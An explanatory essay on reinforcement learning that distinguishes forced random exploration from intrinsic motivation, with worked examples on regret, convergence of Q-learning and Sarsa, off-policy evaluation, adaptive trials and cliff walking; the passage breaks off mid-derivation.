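# Telling forced exploration apart from intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning agents

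## Forced exploration, intrinsic motivation and why they can look alike

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most of a trained agent's actions are easy to explain because they lead to reward. Suppose an agent starts each run in front of four doors. One leads to an exit worth 1 point. The other three lead to empty rooms, where the run ends and the agent earns nothing. Why, after thousands of runs, does the agent still walk into the second room in about one run out of forty?

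An agent may enter a room because its designers forced it to explore. Many learning algorithms make the agent act at random for some minimum share of the time (an exploration floor), for reasons unrelated to that particular room. Or the agent may value the room, because its reward includes something for novelty or because it came to value the room during training. A log of which doors the agent took can be the same in both cases, but the two agents will behave differently once someone changes the settings.

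### Rewards, values and greedy actions

A state is the agent's situation, here its location in the building, and an action is a move it can make there. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The reward that comes from the task is the extrinsic reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. For each state, it can specify a single action or give each action a probability.

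The agent's objective is the total of its rewards over time, not the next one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines this total, the return, as a discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The agent usually has to estimate these values from experience, and the greedy action is the one with the highest current estimate.

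An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore still be the greedy one. If the second room had a back door to a larger reward, maximizing return would be enough to explain the visits. The discount factor also matters, as Murphy shows with a corridor of three cells and a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0.9, the greedy policy takes the shortest path to the reward. With γ = 1, both directions have the same value from the middle cell, since the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. The agent may then wander back and forth before reaching the goal without lowering its return, even with no forced exploration or intrinsic motivation.

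The puzzle therefore concerns deviations, which are actions other than the one the agent estimates will earn the most extrinsic reward. If the agent estimates a reward of 1 point for the exit and 0 for the second room, each visit to the room is a deviation that gives up 1 point of estimated reward.

### Ways of leaving the greedy action

The simplest forced exploration is the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε the agent draws an action uniformly at random from all the available ones, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the resulting probabilities for a state with |A| actions:

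- greedy action: 1 − ε + ε/|A|
- each other action: ε/|A|

Deviations add up to less than ε because the random draw sometimes lands on the greedy action. With four doors and ε = 0.1, the agent picks each non-greedy door with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, or one run in forty, which is the rate in the log. It enters one of the three empty rooms in 7.5% of runs and takes the exit in the other 92.5%.

Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, class ε-greedy as "blind" exploration because nothing the agent has learned guides the random moves. The rule also makes a new random draw at every step, so it rarely takes an agent far. If a room lies three particular non-greedy moves away, with four actions available at each step, the agent reaches it by random moves alone with probability 0.025³, or once in 64,000 attempts. A long, purposeful-looking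 detour would therefore be evidence against ε-greedy, though not against every kind of forced exploration. Amin and colleagues also describe a variant, εz-greedy, in which the agent repeats its randomly drawn action for a random number of steps, so long detours can also arise by chance.

Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, is random in a different way. It gives better-valued actions higher probabilities:

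P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), with the sum over all actions b

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Near zero the agent almost always takes the greedy action, and at very high temperatures it picks nearly uniformly. Murphy compares the two rules in states with only two actions. The table gives the probability that the agent takes the worse action.

| Estimated rewards of the two actions | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, τ = 1 |
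|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 6 and 4 | 5% | 12% |
| 5.1 and 4.9 | 5% | 45% |

Under ε-greedy the size of the mistake makes no difference. Under softmax it makes nearly all the difference.

Under both rules, the agent explores without regard to what it might learn. Directed exploration takes this into account. One standard method, the upper confidence bound, picks the option with the highest value of Q(i) + c√(ln t / N(i)), where t is the number of steps so far, N(i) is the number of times the agent has tried option i, and c sets the strength of the bonus. With c = 1, after 1,000 steps, the agent adds about 0.83 to the value of an option it has tried 10 times and only about 0.12 to that of one it has tried 500 times. The bonus is a proxy for the agent's uncertainty about an option, and it shrinks as the agent tries that option again.

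An intrinsic reward changes something deeper in the agent, namely the quantity that it learns to maximise:

r = r(extrinsic) + β × r(intrinsic)

The second term comes from the agent's own experience, for instance from how new a state is or how badly the agent predicted it, and β sets its weight. Curiosity algorithms differ mainly in how they compute this term. The upper-confidence bonus affects only the agent's choice of action and doesn't change the estimates Q, whereas an intrinsic reward is included in the estimates, so the steps that lead to the room gain value along with the room itself. Murphy applies "intrinsic reward" to any exploration bonus that designers add to the regular reward, while Amin and colleagues reserve "intrinsically motivated" for methods that explore without using extrinsic reward at all, and put methods that add bonuses to extrinsic reward in a separate class.

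These mechanisms can produce the same log. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 enters the second room in 2.5% of its runs. If the exit is valued at 1 and each empty room at 0, a softmax agent with a temperature of about 0.277 has exactly the same four probabilities. A third agent has no randomness and β = 0.5, and the second room's intrinsic reward grows while the agent stays away. Once that reward passes 2, the room is worth more than the exit. If the growth takes forty runs and the agent's estimates keep up with it, this agent also enters the room about once every forty runs. Someone who only counts visits cannot tell the three agents apart. The timing would identify the third, since its visits come at regular intervals and those of the others do not, but a less regular intrinsic reward would make even that difference harder to detect.

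Raising the exit's reward from 1 to 2 distinguishes the ε-greedy agent from the softmax agent. The ε-greedy agent still enters the second room in 2.5% of runs, while the softmax agent's rate falls to about 0.07%.

### Four explanations of an unrewarded action

The most mechanical explanation is a floor, meaning a fixed minimum rate of random choices that override whatever the agent has learned. A uniform floor treats the second room like any other. It predicts that the agent enters all the empty rooms equally often, at a rate that doesn't depend on the reward for exiting, and that the visits end when the designers set ε to zero. If the agent entered the second room in 10% of its runs with ε = 0.1, random draws would account for 2.5 percentage points and the rest would need another cause. Softmax choice also gets its randomness from the designers, but it has no fixed minimum, and it makes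 visits rarer when the agent must give up more reward to make them. Seeing that pattern therefore does not by itself prove that the agent values the room.

The agent may also be checking whether something has changed, since an exit can move and a room that was empty yesterday may hold the prize today. Amin and colleagues point to an early study of changing mazes, where an agent had to keep taking apparently worse actions to learn efficiently, even though this could reduce its reward in the short run. This is instrumental exploration, in which the agent tries something now because the information may bring more extrinsic reward later. If the agent is exploring for this reason, its visits should become less frequent as it becomes sure of what the room holds, and should stop when no future run remains in which the information could increase its reward.

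The agent may also value the room itself, through an intrinsic reward or some other preference produced by training. If so, it should keep going in when the information can no longer help it earn points and the random draw is off, as long as the points it loses by entering are fewer than the room is worth to it. A novelty reward may fade with each visit, so the agent need not keep going in for ever.

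Error and habit are also possible explanations, and they are easy to overlook. The agent may overestimate the room's value because of a few misleading early runs, or its policy may retain a response from an earlier version of the task, in which the second door was the way out. In either case, the visits should follow the agent's training history more closely than the current payoffs, and further learning should remove them. An agent with a wrong estimate still takes the action it estimates to be best, so strictly speaking it is not deviating. However, an observer who knows the true payoffs but not the agent's estimates will record a deviation.

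One agent can use several of these at once. For example, an agent with a novelty reward can also follow an ε-greedy rule. Some of its visits then come from random draws and others don't, and you can't tell from an individual visit which kind it is.

### What counts as a preference

"Preference" has a narrow, functional meaning here. An agent has a preference for an activity when its own valuation selects the activity and the agent gives up some extrinsic reward for it. A visit caused by the floor doesn't meet this condition, because a random draw selects it instead of the valuation. The wanderer in the undiscounted corridor doesn't meet it either, because it loses no extrinsic reward by wandering. Instrumental exploration also fails, because the agent gives up a point now but expects to gain more points later.

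A designer wrote both the novelty reward and the floor, but the definition does not depend on who wrote them. A floor leaves the agent's estimates of the room unchanged and sends it through the door regardless. An intrinsic reward raises the estimate, and the agent then goes through the door by the same procedure that takes it to the exit on other runs. The visit is the greedy action with respect to total reward and a deviation only with respect to extrinsic reward.

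An extra reward term in the code doesn't guarantee a preference either. Designers sometimes add a reward to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. Yuan explains that if the extra reward takes the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to every state and s′ is the state that follows s, the best policies with it are also the best policies without it. The agent therefore has no reason to sacrifice task reward in the long run. Intrinsic rewards need not have this form, and Yuan notes that they may change which policy is optimal. A well-trained agent can end up giving up task reward for its visits only if they do.

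An agent can meet the functional definition of intrinsic motivation whether or not it feels anything. Psychologists do link human motivation to feelings. Amin and colleagues summarise that literature as saying that intrinsic motivation leads to an inherent satisfaction in doing the task, while extrinsic motivation aims at some separate outcome. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the idea and turned it into a number in the reward formula. The agent at the four doors could meet the functional definition with a table of four estimates, one per door, in which the entry for the second room is the largest. We can't tell from counting its visits whether anything could be pleasant for such a system.

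The theoretical literature uses "preference" in an equally thin sense. The "reward hypothesis" holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes, and researchers have made the question precise in terms of preference relations over trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. Saying that an agent prefers one trajectory to another means only that it ranks the first higher. For example, an agent has a preference for visiting the room if it ranks a trajectory with 9 points and a visit higher than one with 10 points and no visit.

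### Why the answer matters

A floor is a setting. Designers can lower it during training, and many do: Yuan gives the schedule ε = 1/√t as an example, under which ε has dropped to 0.01 after 10,000 attempts and the deviations at four doors to 0.75%. They can also set it to zero on the day they deploy the agent, and from then on the random visits are gone. (Its effects on what the agent learned may remain, since some algorithms learn values that take their own random steps into account.)

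A preference is stored in the agent's learned estimates, so changing that setting doesn't affect it. If the agent has already stopped learning, even deleting the intrinsic reward from the code has no effect, because the estimates that lead it into the room stay the same.

Suppose an observer sees the visits during training, attributes them to ε = 0.1 and predicts none after deployment. If a preference caused the visits and they continue at the same rate, the agent will make about 25,000 of them in its first million runs. Conversely, an observer who mistakes random draws for curiosity will expect the agent to seek out empty rooms in other buildings, and may try to train away a preference it never had.

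## Bandits, Atari agents and adaptive trials: why designers impose a minimum rate of random actions

An exploration floor lowers an agent's reward, since most of the random actions it forces earn less than the greedy action would. Designers accept this loss because the random actions produce information for the agent or for people who later study its records.

Forced exploration can be necessary even in a bandit, a task with one situation and a fixed set of options, each with its own unknown average reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a bandit with two options. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.75. An agent without forced exploration tries each option once and from then on takes the one with the higher average so far. In one run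 out of four, the second option gives 0 on its only trial, and the agent never takes it again, so it never corrects its estimate. It then receives an average of 0.25 less per step than the second option would give, or about 250,000 less over a million steps.

The agent gets trapped because it sees only the reward of the option it takes. If it saw both rewards at every step, greedy choice would work. With this partial feedback, even a floor of ε = 0.01 gets the agent out of the trap, because a random draw then lands on the second option about once in 200 steps and the agent's average for that option climbs towards 0.75.

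### Trying every action without end

The oldest argument for forced exploration comes from proofs that an agent's estimates converge to the true optimal values if learning continues forever. The classic proofs cover tabular methods, which store a separate estimate for each state-action pair. The agent updates an estimate only when it takes that action in that state, so the estimate for a pair it stops visiting keeps any error it has.

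Two tabular methods need different amounts of exploration. In Q-learning, after moving to a new state s′, the agent adjusts its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, b), with the maximum over all actions b.

In Sarsa it adjusts towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action it actually takes next.

Q-learning therefore estimates the value of acting greedily from the next step on, whatever the agent actually does. It converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that even a fully random policy is enough. Kearns and Singh point out that the proof doesn't specify how the agent should make all those visits. The proof also gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

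Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, random steps included. Its estimates can reach the optimal values only if the random steps die out. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that Sarsa converges under a condition they named "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It has two parts:

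- the agent takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often;
- in the limit, the agent acts greedily with probability 1.

A constant ε satisfies the first part and violates the second. Setting ε to zero after a while does the reverse. Singh and colleagues show that ε = c/n(s) satisfies both, where n(s) counts the agent's visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the expected number of random draws does too, though extremely slowly. At the four doors, with c = 0.9, random draws send the agent through the second door about three times in the first million runs.

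The guarantee fails if ε decays slightly faster, as 0.9/n². The expected number of random visits to the second room is then about 0.37 over the agent's unlimited future, and the probability that there are none is about two in three. Rawson and Balan (2022), in *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning*, call this starvation.

Counting visits to each state separately, as Singh and colleagues do, also matters. Suppose instead that ε falls as 1/m with the episode number m in every state, and that a room lies two random moves from the greedy path. The chance of reaching the room then falls as 1/m², which is too fast. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) avoids this by limiting how quickly exploration fades, so that the chance of visiting any state-action pair in episode m stays above some constant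 divided by m.

These results support continuing to explore indefinitely, which is a weaker requirement than a fixed minimum rate. They also don't cover very large or continuous state spaces, where the agent can't visit every state repeatedly. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concludes that ε-greedy loses its convergence guarantee there. Agents also sometimes do well without forced exploration. Singh and colleagues mention the best backgammon program of the 1990s and systems for controlling elevators, all of which learned while acting greedily.

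### What a random step costs

Convergence concerns what happens in the limit of infinitely many steps. Regret is the total reward an agent gives up along the way compared with always taking the best option.

A constant ε reduces expected reward by a fixed amount per step, even long after the agent has identified the better option. If two options have average rewards that differ by 0.1, and ε = 0.1, the agent chooses at random on a tenth of the steps and picks the worse option half of those times. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step, or 5,000 over a million steps.

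With a smaller ε, the agent loses less reward per step to random actions but takes longer to learn which option is best. Foster and Rakhlin derive the ε that best balances these effects for A options and T steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their proof splits the regret into two parts.

The random steps cost at most εT, because there are about εT of them and none can lose more than 1. The greedy steps cost something only when the estimates are wrong. By step t, the random draws alone have sampled every option about εt/A times, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. So the error at step t is at most about √(A/(εt)). Adding this up over all T steps gives about √(AT/ε). Leaving out constants and logarithms,

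regret ≤ √(AT/ε) + εT.

As ε rises, the first term falls and the second grows. They are equal when ε = (A/T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of order A^(1/3) T^(2/3). The regret per step approaches zero as T grows, which no constant ε can achieve. For two options and a million steps, this formula gives ε ≈ 0.013. With the gap of 0.1, the random draws add about 630 to the regret instead of 5,000.

This choice requires knowing T in advance. Rawson and Balan instead let ε fall over time as 1/t^p. They study a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a description of each new case before choosing, and use a neural network to predict the rewards. Their upper bound on the loss per step shrinks fastest when p = 1/3, so ε again depends on a cube root. The table shows how much data different schedules force the agent to collect when it has five actions.

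| Schedule | Random draws in a million steps | Random draws per action |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 throughout | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| ε = 1/t^(1/3) | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| ε = 1/t | 14 | 3 |

Three samples per action are very few for training a network, though ε = 1/t still converges in theory. Rawson and Balan used that schedule in an experiment where the agent saw five images of handwritten digits and had to pick the largest digit. With a convolutional network, the agent approached the best possible reward. With a network of one small hidden layer, it didn't, because that network could not learn to recognize the digits, and more data from extra random draws would not have fixed this.

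ε-greedy is also wasteful, because it samples a hopeless option as often as a promising one. The upper-confidence rule, which adds a bonus for rarely tried options, has regret of order √(AT) up to logarithms, and Foster and Rakhlin show that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Nor does forced exploration have to be spread over the whole run to reach T^(2/3). An agent can act at random for a well-chosen number of steps and then commit to the best-looking option for good. In that case, its random visits to an empty room would stop during training, with no change to ε on the day of deployment.

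### When the task changes

The regret bounds above assume that each option's average reward stays fixed. If it can change, an agent with a decaying floor can be very slow to find an option that has become better. Suppose that after a million runs the prize moves from the exit to the second room. An agent with a constant ε of 0.1 has an even chance of opening the second door within 28 runs. An agent with ε = 0.9/n needs about 21 million further runs for the same chance. It can learn that the prize has left the exit, but if the exit still gives some reward, its greedy choices will not lead it to look elsewhere.

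Singh and colleagues describe a trade-off between decaying and persistent exploration. An agent whose exploration decays can eventually act optimally but adapts more and more slowly, while an agent that keeps exploring can always adapt but never becomes fully optimal. The early study of changing mazes that Amin and colleagues cite favours persistent exploration.

Forced random actions serve the same purpose as instrumental exploration, but only the designers have weighed the benefit. An ε-greedy agent picks a random door just as often in its last run, when the information can no longer help.

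### Learning about other policies from old records

A company that runs a recommendation system often wants to know how a different policy would have performed, without deploying it. The old system's records may not be enough, because they show only the results of the actions it took. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

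Known random probabilities solve this problem. Let μ(a) be the probability with which the old policy took action a, π(a) the probability under the new policy, and q(a) the action's average reward. The value of the new policy is

V = Σ π(a) q(a), with the sum over all actions.

Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a) doesn't change it:

V = Σ μ(a) × [π(a)/μ(a)] × q(a).

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the old policy, and the records contain such actions. An analyst can therefore estimate V by multiplying each recorded reward by the weight π(a)/μ(a) and taking the mean. This is called inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability μ(a). If the old policy rarely took an action, each recorded instance of it counts for more. When the probabilities depend on the situation, the analyst uses the ones that applied at each step.

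The method fails if μ(a) is zero for an action that the new policy takes, because no record of that action exists. A floor prevents this and also limits the weights. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the old policy took every action with probability at least 0.1/10 = 0.01. Since π(a) is at most 1, no weight can exceed 100.

Suppose the new policy always takes action 7, which was never the greedy action. In a million recorded steps, the old policy took action 7 about 10,000 times. Those steps get a weight of 100 and all others get a weight of 0. If action 7 earned 0.6 on average, the estimate is 10,000 × 100 × 0.6 / 1,000,000 = 0.6. With rewards between 0 and 1, its standard error is at most 0.01. If the designers had used ε = 0.001, the weights could reach 10,000 and the standard error could reach 0.1. The estimate would then be nearly useless for comparing similar policies.

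Softmax gives every action some probability but sets no useful limit on the inverse-probability weights. With two actions valued at 9 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the worse action gets a weight of about 3,000, and this weight grows exponentially with the difference in value.

For tasks with many steps, the analyst has to multiply the weights along the sequence. If each weight is capped at 100, their product over 20 steps can still reach 10⁴⁰, so a floor that works well for single decisions may help little with long episodes.

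### Adaptive trials

In an adaptive trial, researchers change the chance of each treatment as results come in. Mobile health was among the early uses of contextual bandits. In one project, HeartSteps, a phone app suggests short walks to people who sit too much. In its adaptive version, a bandit algorithm uses a participant's earlier responses to set the probability of sending a suggestion. The researchers keep that probability away from 0 and 1, so the app is never certain to send a suggestion or to withhold one.

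Researchers running adaptive trials of activity suggestions set limits on the probability of sending one because they want to learn whether the suggestions work, as well as to help the current participants. Suppose a trial keeps the probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and makes five decisions a day for 90 days. Of a participant's 450 decisions, at least 90 on average will then result in a suggestion and at least 90 in no suggestion, however strongly the algorithm favours one of them. Without the limits, the algorithm might send a suggestion every time from the second week onward. If the participant then walked more in the tenth week, the researchers would have no recent decisions without a suggestion for comparison and could not tell the effect of the suggestions from that of better weather.

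The limits also help analysts correct a statistical bias. An adaptive algorithm samples a treatment more after lucky results and less after unlucky ones, so an unluckily low average tends to stay uncorrected. In Foster and Rakhlin's two-option example, the greedy agent records an average of 0 for the better option in a quarter of runs, although the option's true average is 0.75. Analysts can remove this bias by weighting each result by the inverse of the treatment's probability at the time, and with a lower limit of 0.2 no weight exceeds 5. The drawback is that a participant who never responds to suggestions, or finds them irritating, still gets one at a fifth of the decision points.

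Nobody would take such a message as a sign that the algorithm likes sending messages, because the protocol states the limits and their purpose, and the system records the probability of every decision. An observer of an unfamiliar agent usually has none of this information.

### Agents that reason about their own actions

A rather different argument for forced exploration comes from decision theory. Some agents predict the results of their actions using a model of the world that includes themselves. Such an agent might define the expected reward of an action a as the average reward given that it takes a:

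E[R | a] = Σ R × P(R and a) / P(a), with the sum over possible rewards R.

If the agent is certain that it won't take action a, then P(a) = 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The expected reward of a is therefore undefined, so the agent can't compare a with the other actions.

Decision theorists illustrate the danger with a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note. An agent that is already sure it will take the five can accept the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing", because in ordinary logic an if-then statement counts as true when its first half is false. It then takes the five because it believes that statement, which makes its original certainty correct.

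A minimum rate of random actions prevents this. With ε = 0.01, the agent takes each note with probability at least 0.005, so both expected rewards are well defined. When a random draw makes it take the ten, it observes a reward of ten dollars.

The objection is that a forced action may have different results from the same action taken by choice. For example, a doorkeeper who can read the agent's program might leave 10 points in the second room only if the agent's own estimates select that door. The agent then finds the room empty on every forced visit. It correctly learns that its visits earn nothing and keeps taking the exit for 1 point, although it would earn 10 if it chose the room. Raising ε doesn't help, because it only adds more forced visits.

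I think the objection is right, but it covers a limited set of cases.

In an ordinary building, a room's contents do not depend on why someone opens the door, so a forced visit is as informative as a chosen one. Randomised trials rely on the same independence. They assign treatments at random so that the reasons for giving a treatment can't distort the comparison. When another party can inspect or predict the agent, the agent's reasons for acting affect the outcome, and choosing at random removes those reasons.

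Forced random actions can also mislead when an action helps only if certain later actions follow it. For example, a medicine that works only after a week of daily doses will look useless in a record of single random doses.

### Exploration schedules in practice

DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images, combined Q-learning with a neural network and an ε-greedy rule. In the 2015 version, training began with ε = 1, so every action was random. The designers lowered ε linearly to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there. They kept a floor of 0.05 when they tested the trained agent. The agent chose an action every fourth frame, or 4,500 times in five minutes of play at 60 frames per second. About 225 of those choices were random, so a recording of the finished agent contained many moves that its estimates did not select.

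Designers largely set such schedules by trial and error. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *ε-BMC*, report that performance is highly sensitive to ε, that the best value differs between tasks, and that the usual schedules lower ε over time regardless of what the agent has learned. Their method compares two models of future reward, one that uses the agent's current estimates and one that averages over all actions equally. It treats ε as the weight of evidence for the second model and updates it by Bayes' rule as returns come in. In their experiments, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned schedules. Such an agent makes fewer random moves as its estimates improve, which an observer could easily mistake for fading curiosity.

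Many current systems have no separate ε. Foster and Rakhlin call policy-gradient methods the workhorse of deep reinforcement learning. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the agent samples from the result, often with an entropy bonus to keep the probabilities spread out. For contextual bandits, companies including Uber and Expedia have deployed inverse gap weighting, which gives each option the probability

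p = 1/(λ + η × gap).

The gap is the option's estimated shortfall from the best one, η sets how strongly the rule favours good options, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This rule complicates the comparison of ε-greedy and softmax at the four doors. With η ≈ 39, an exit worth 1 and empty rooms worth 0, the agent enters the second room in 2.5% of runs, as before. If the exit's reward rises to 2, the rate falls to about 1.3%, between the unchanged rate of ε-greedy and the 0.07% of softmax. A designer can therefore impose randomness that declines moderately as the agent gives up more reward by entering the room, and one might expect the same decline in an agent that values the room somewhat.

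### A lock with twenty steps

Random actions work well in many Atari games but fail badly in some very simple tasks. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a combination lock. At each of 20 steps, the agent chooses between a good action that moves it forward and a bad one that ends its progress for that episode. It gets a reward only for the last good action. An agent that plays at random opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes, and until then it learns nothing about which actions are good.

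ε-greedy can do even worse than pure random play. If the agent's current greedy action is the bad one at every step, then with ε = 0.1 it takes the good action with probability only 0.05 each time. It would open the lock about once in 10²⁶ episodes. Algorithms that add a bonus for rarely tried actions, and pass that bonus back to the steps leading there, need a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the length of the lock. Curiosity bonuses build on a similar idea.

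Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain why the same rule can succeed in one task and fail in another. Function approximation means that the agent estimates values with a formula or a neural network instead of a table. They ask how easily random deviations from the current greedy policy can reveal a better policy. For a task with a finite number of states, their measure is

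α = (improvement in return) / √c,

for whichever better policy makes this largest. The factor c compares how often the two policies visit a state and action with how often the exploring agent does, in the worst case. If the better policy relies on situations that the exploring agent almost never reaches, c is huge and α is tiny.

The agent gives up a bad set of estimates after at most about H²d/α² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode and d measures how complex the possible value estimates are. Dann and colleagues also prove that ε-greedy needs at least about d/α² episodes in some tasks, so the dependence on α is unavoidable.

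The lock shows how much the placement of rewards matters, even when the number of steps, the actions and ε stay the same. Suppose the greedy action is wrong at all 20 steps and ε = 0.1. If the only reward is 1 for opening the lock, the only better policy is the one that opens it, and both c and 1/α² are about 10²⁶. If the same reward is split into 0.05 for each correct step, the agent can improve by getting one more step right. That gains only 0.05, but a single random move is enough to discover it. Even near the end of the lock, c is only about 53 and 1/α² is about 21,000.

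The guarantee assumes that ε stays constant, that the agent fits its estimates to the data exactly, and that it can represent the true values. Real neural networks only approximate this. Without such assumptions, the results for tables can fail. For example, Sarsa with ε-greedy exploration can oscillate forever even with a simple linear formula for the values. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to practice in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, which analyses deep Q-networks with ε-greedy exploration and two standard training devices, a store of past experience and a second network that provides the learning targets. They describe their convergence result as the first for this practical setting.

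Outside simulation, safety also limits how much randomness designers can use. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can make a robot repeat unsafe actions, because a uniform draw is as likely to pick an action that has already caused damage as one the robot has never tried.

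## Cliff walking and Whisky and Gold: what agents learn from their own random actions

An agent learns from all its actions, including the random ones a floor forces on it, so a floor can change the agent's estimates as well as its behavior. The agent may learn to avoid a place, or to stay in one, without any intrinsic reward for doing so, and this behavior can continue after the random actions stop.

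### A walk along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning illustrates this with cliff walking. An agent has to get from one end of a cliff to the other, and the shortest path runs along the edge.

In a simple version of cliff walking, the start and the goal stand on solid ground with ten squares of ledge between them, and a row of safe ground lies above the ledge. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and it loses 1 point for each move. If it moves down from the ledge, it falls off the cliff, loses 100 points instead, and the run ends. The path along the ledge takes 11 moves and the path through the upper row takes 13, so an agent that never acts at random should take the ledge.

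With ε = 0.1 and four actions, as at the four doors, an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling at each square, or 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22% over ten squares. From the upper row, the agent falls only if it randomly moves down twice in succession, a total risk of about 0.6%. Ignoring the time lost to harmless random moves, the agent averages about −32 per run along the edge and about −14 along the upper row.

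Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to the falls. Suppose the agent has been walking along the edge for a long time. It steps from the fourth ledge square to the fifth, where a random action sends it over the cliff.

Under Q-learning, the target for moving right from the fourth square is −1 plus the highest estimate at the fifth. That estimate is −6, for moving right six more times, so the target is −7. The fall then pushes the estimate for moving down from the fifth square towards −100. But moving down was never the best action there, so lowering its estimate doesn't change the maximum or the estimates for earlier squares. After thousands of falls, the agent's estimates at the start are still −11 for the edge and −13 for the upper row, so it keeps to the edge and still falls in about 22% of its training runs.

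Under Sarsa, the target for moving right from the fourth square is −1 plus the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. The agent usually moves right again, but about once in forty visits it moves down, and the target is then −101 instead of about −7. These rare targets lower the average by more than 2 points. The lower estimate then becomes part of the target for the third square, which has its own risk of a fall, and so on back to the start. Eventually the estimates along the edge drop below those for the upper row, and the agent takes the detour.

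This makes Sarsa an on-policy method, because it evaluates the policy the agent is following, and Q-learning an off-policy one. In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019) attribute the better results of on-policy methods during training to this difference.

Suppose the designers stop all learning and set ε to zero. The Q-learning agent walks along the edge, never falls and scores −11. The Sarsa agent still takes the detour and scores −13, because it learned its value estimates when random actions could still send it off the cliff. Those estimates are now out of date, but they still rank the detour highest for extrinsic reward, so the agent isn't deviating from what it estimates to be the best path. A floor-removal test on its own would suggest that the agent likes the upper row or dislikes heights, although its reward includes neither preference.

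Switching learning back on may not help, because with ε at zero the agent never steps onto the ledge and so never finds out that it has become safe. If the designers had lowered ε gradually, under the conditions Singh and colleagues set out, the Sarsa agent would have gone back to the edge. In this example, the two paths are about equally good at ε = 0.008, where the expected loss from falling equals the 2 points the agent loses by taking the detour. One could therefore train several copies with different minimum values of ε. If the copies trained below 0.008 keep to the edge and the others don't, the minimum ε explains the detour. If an intrinsic reward for the upper row were worth more than 2 points, it would produce the detour in all the copies.

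### The floor as part of the world

Shani and colleagues describe in general terms what an agent learns if it accounts for its own forced exploration. With probability α, the agent follows a fixed policy π₀ regardless of the action it has chosen. Otherwise, it takes the chosen action. For ε-greedy, π₀ draws uniformly from all the actions and α equals ε. The problem is to find the choices that yield the most reward under this forced exploration.

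They solve it by moving the floor from the agent into the environment. The result is a surrogate decision process, a second version of the task with altered rewards and movements:

- surrogate reward = (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r₀(s)
- surrogate transition probability = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P₀(s′ | s)

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and r₀ and P₀ are the corresponding averages when π₀ picks the action. On the ledge, choosing "right" in the surrogate process takes the agent to the next square with probability 0.925 and over the cliff with probability 0.025. Any policy earns the same in the surrogate process without a floor as in the real task with one, so the best policy is the same in both.

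An agent that sometimes moves at random on a calm cliff should therefore learn the same path as an agent that never moves at random on a windy cliff, if the wind has the same probabilities as the random moves. Someone who saw only the finished policy could not tell which agent had learned it.

In a task with a single decision, a uniform floor can cause random visits to the second room but can't make the agent learn to choose it. At the four doors with ε = 0.1, the surrogate reward is 0.925 for the exit and 0.025 for each empty room. The floor shrinks the gap between them but adds the same amount to every door, so the exit still has the highest surrogate reward. A uniform floor can create an apparent preference only if there are later steps at which a random move loses more reward on one route than on another.

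How much reward can an agent lose in this way? Let L(s) be the expected loss from taking one action by π₀ in state s and acting optimally from then on, and let L be the largest such loss in any state. L is small if the agent can easily recover from a random move and large near a cliff. Shani and colleagues prove that the value of the best policy under the floor falls short of the optimal value by at most

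αL / (1 − γ).

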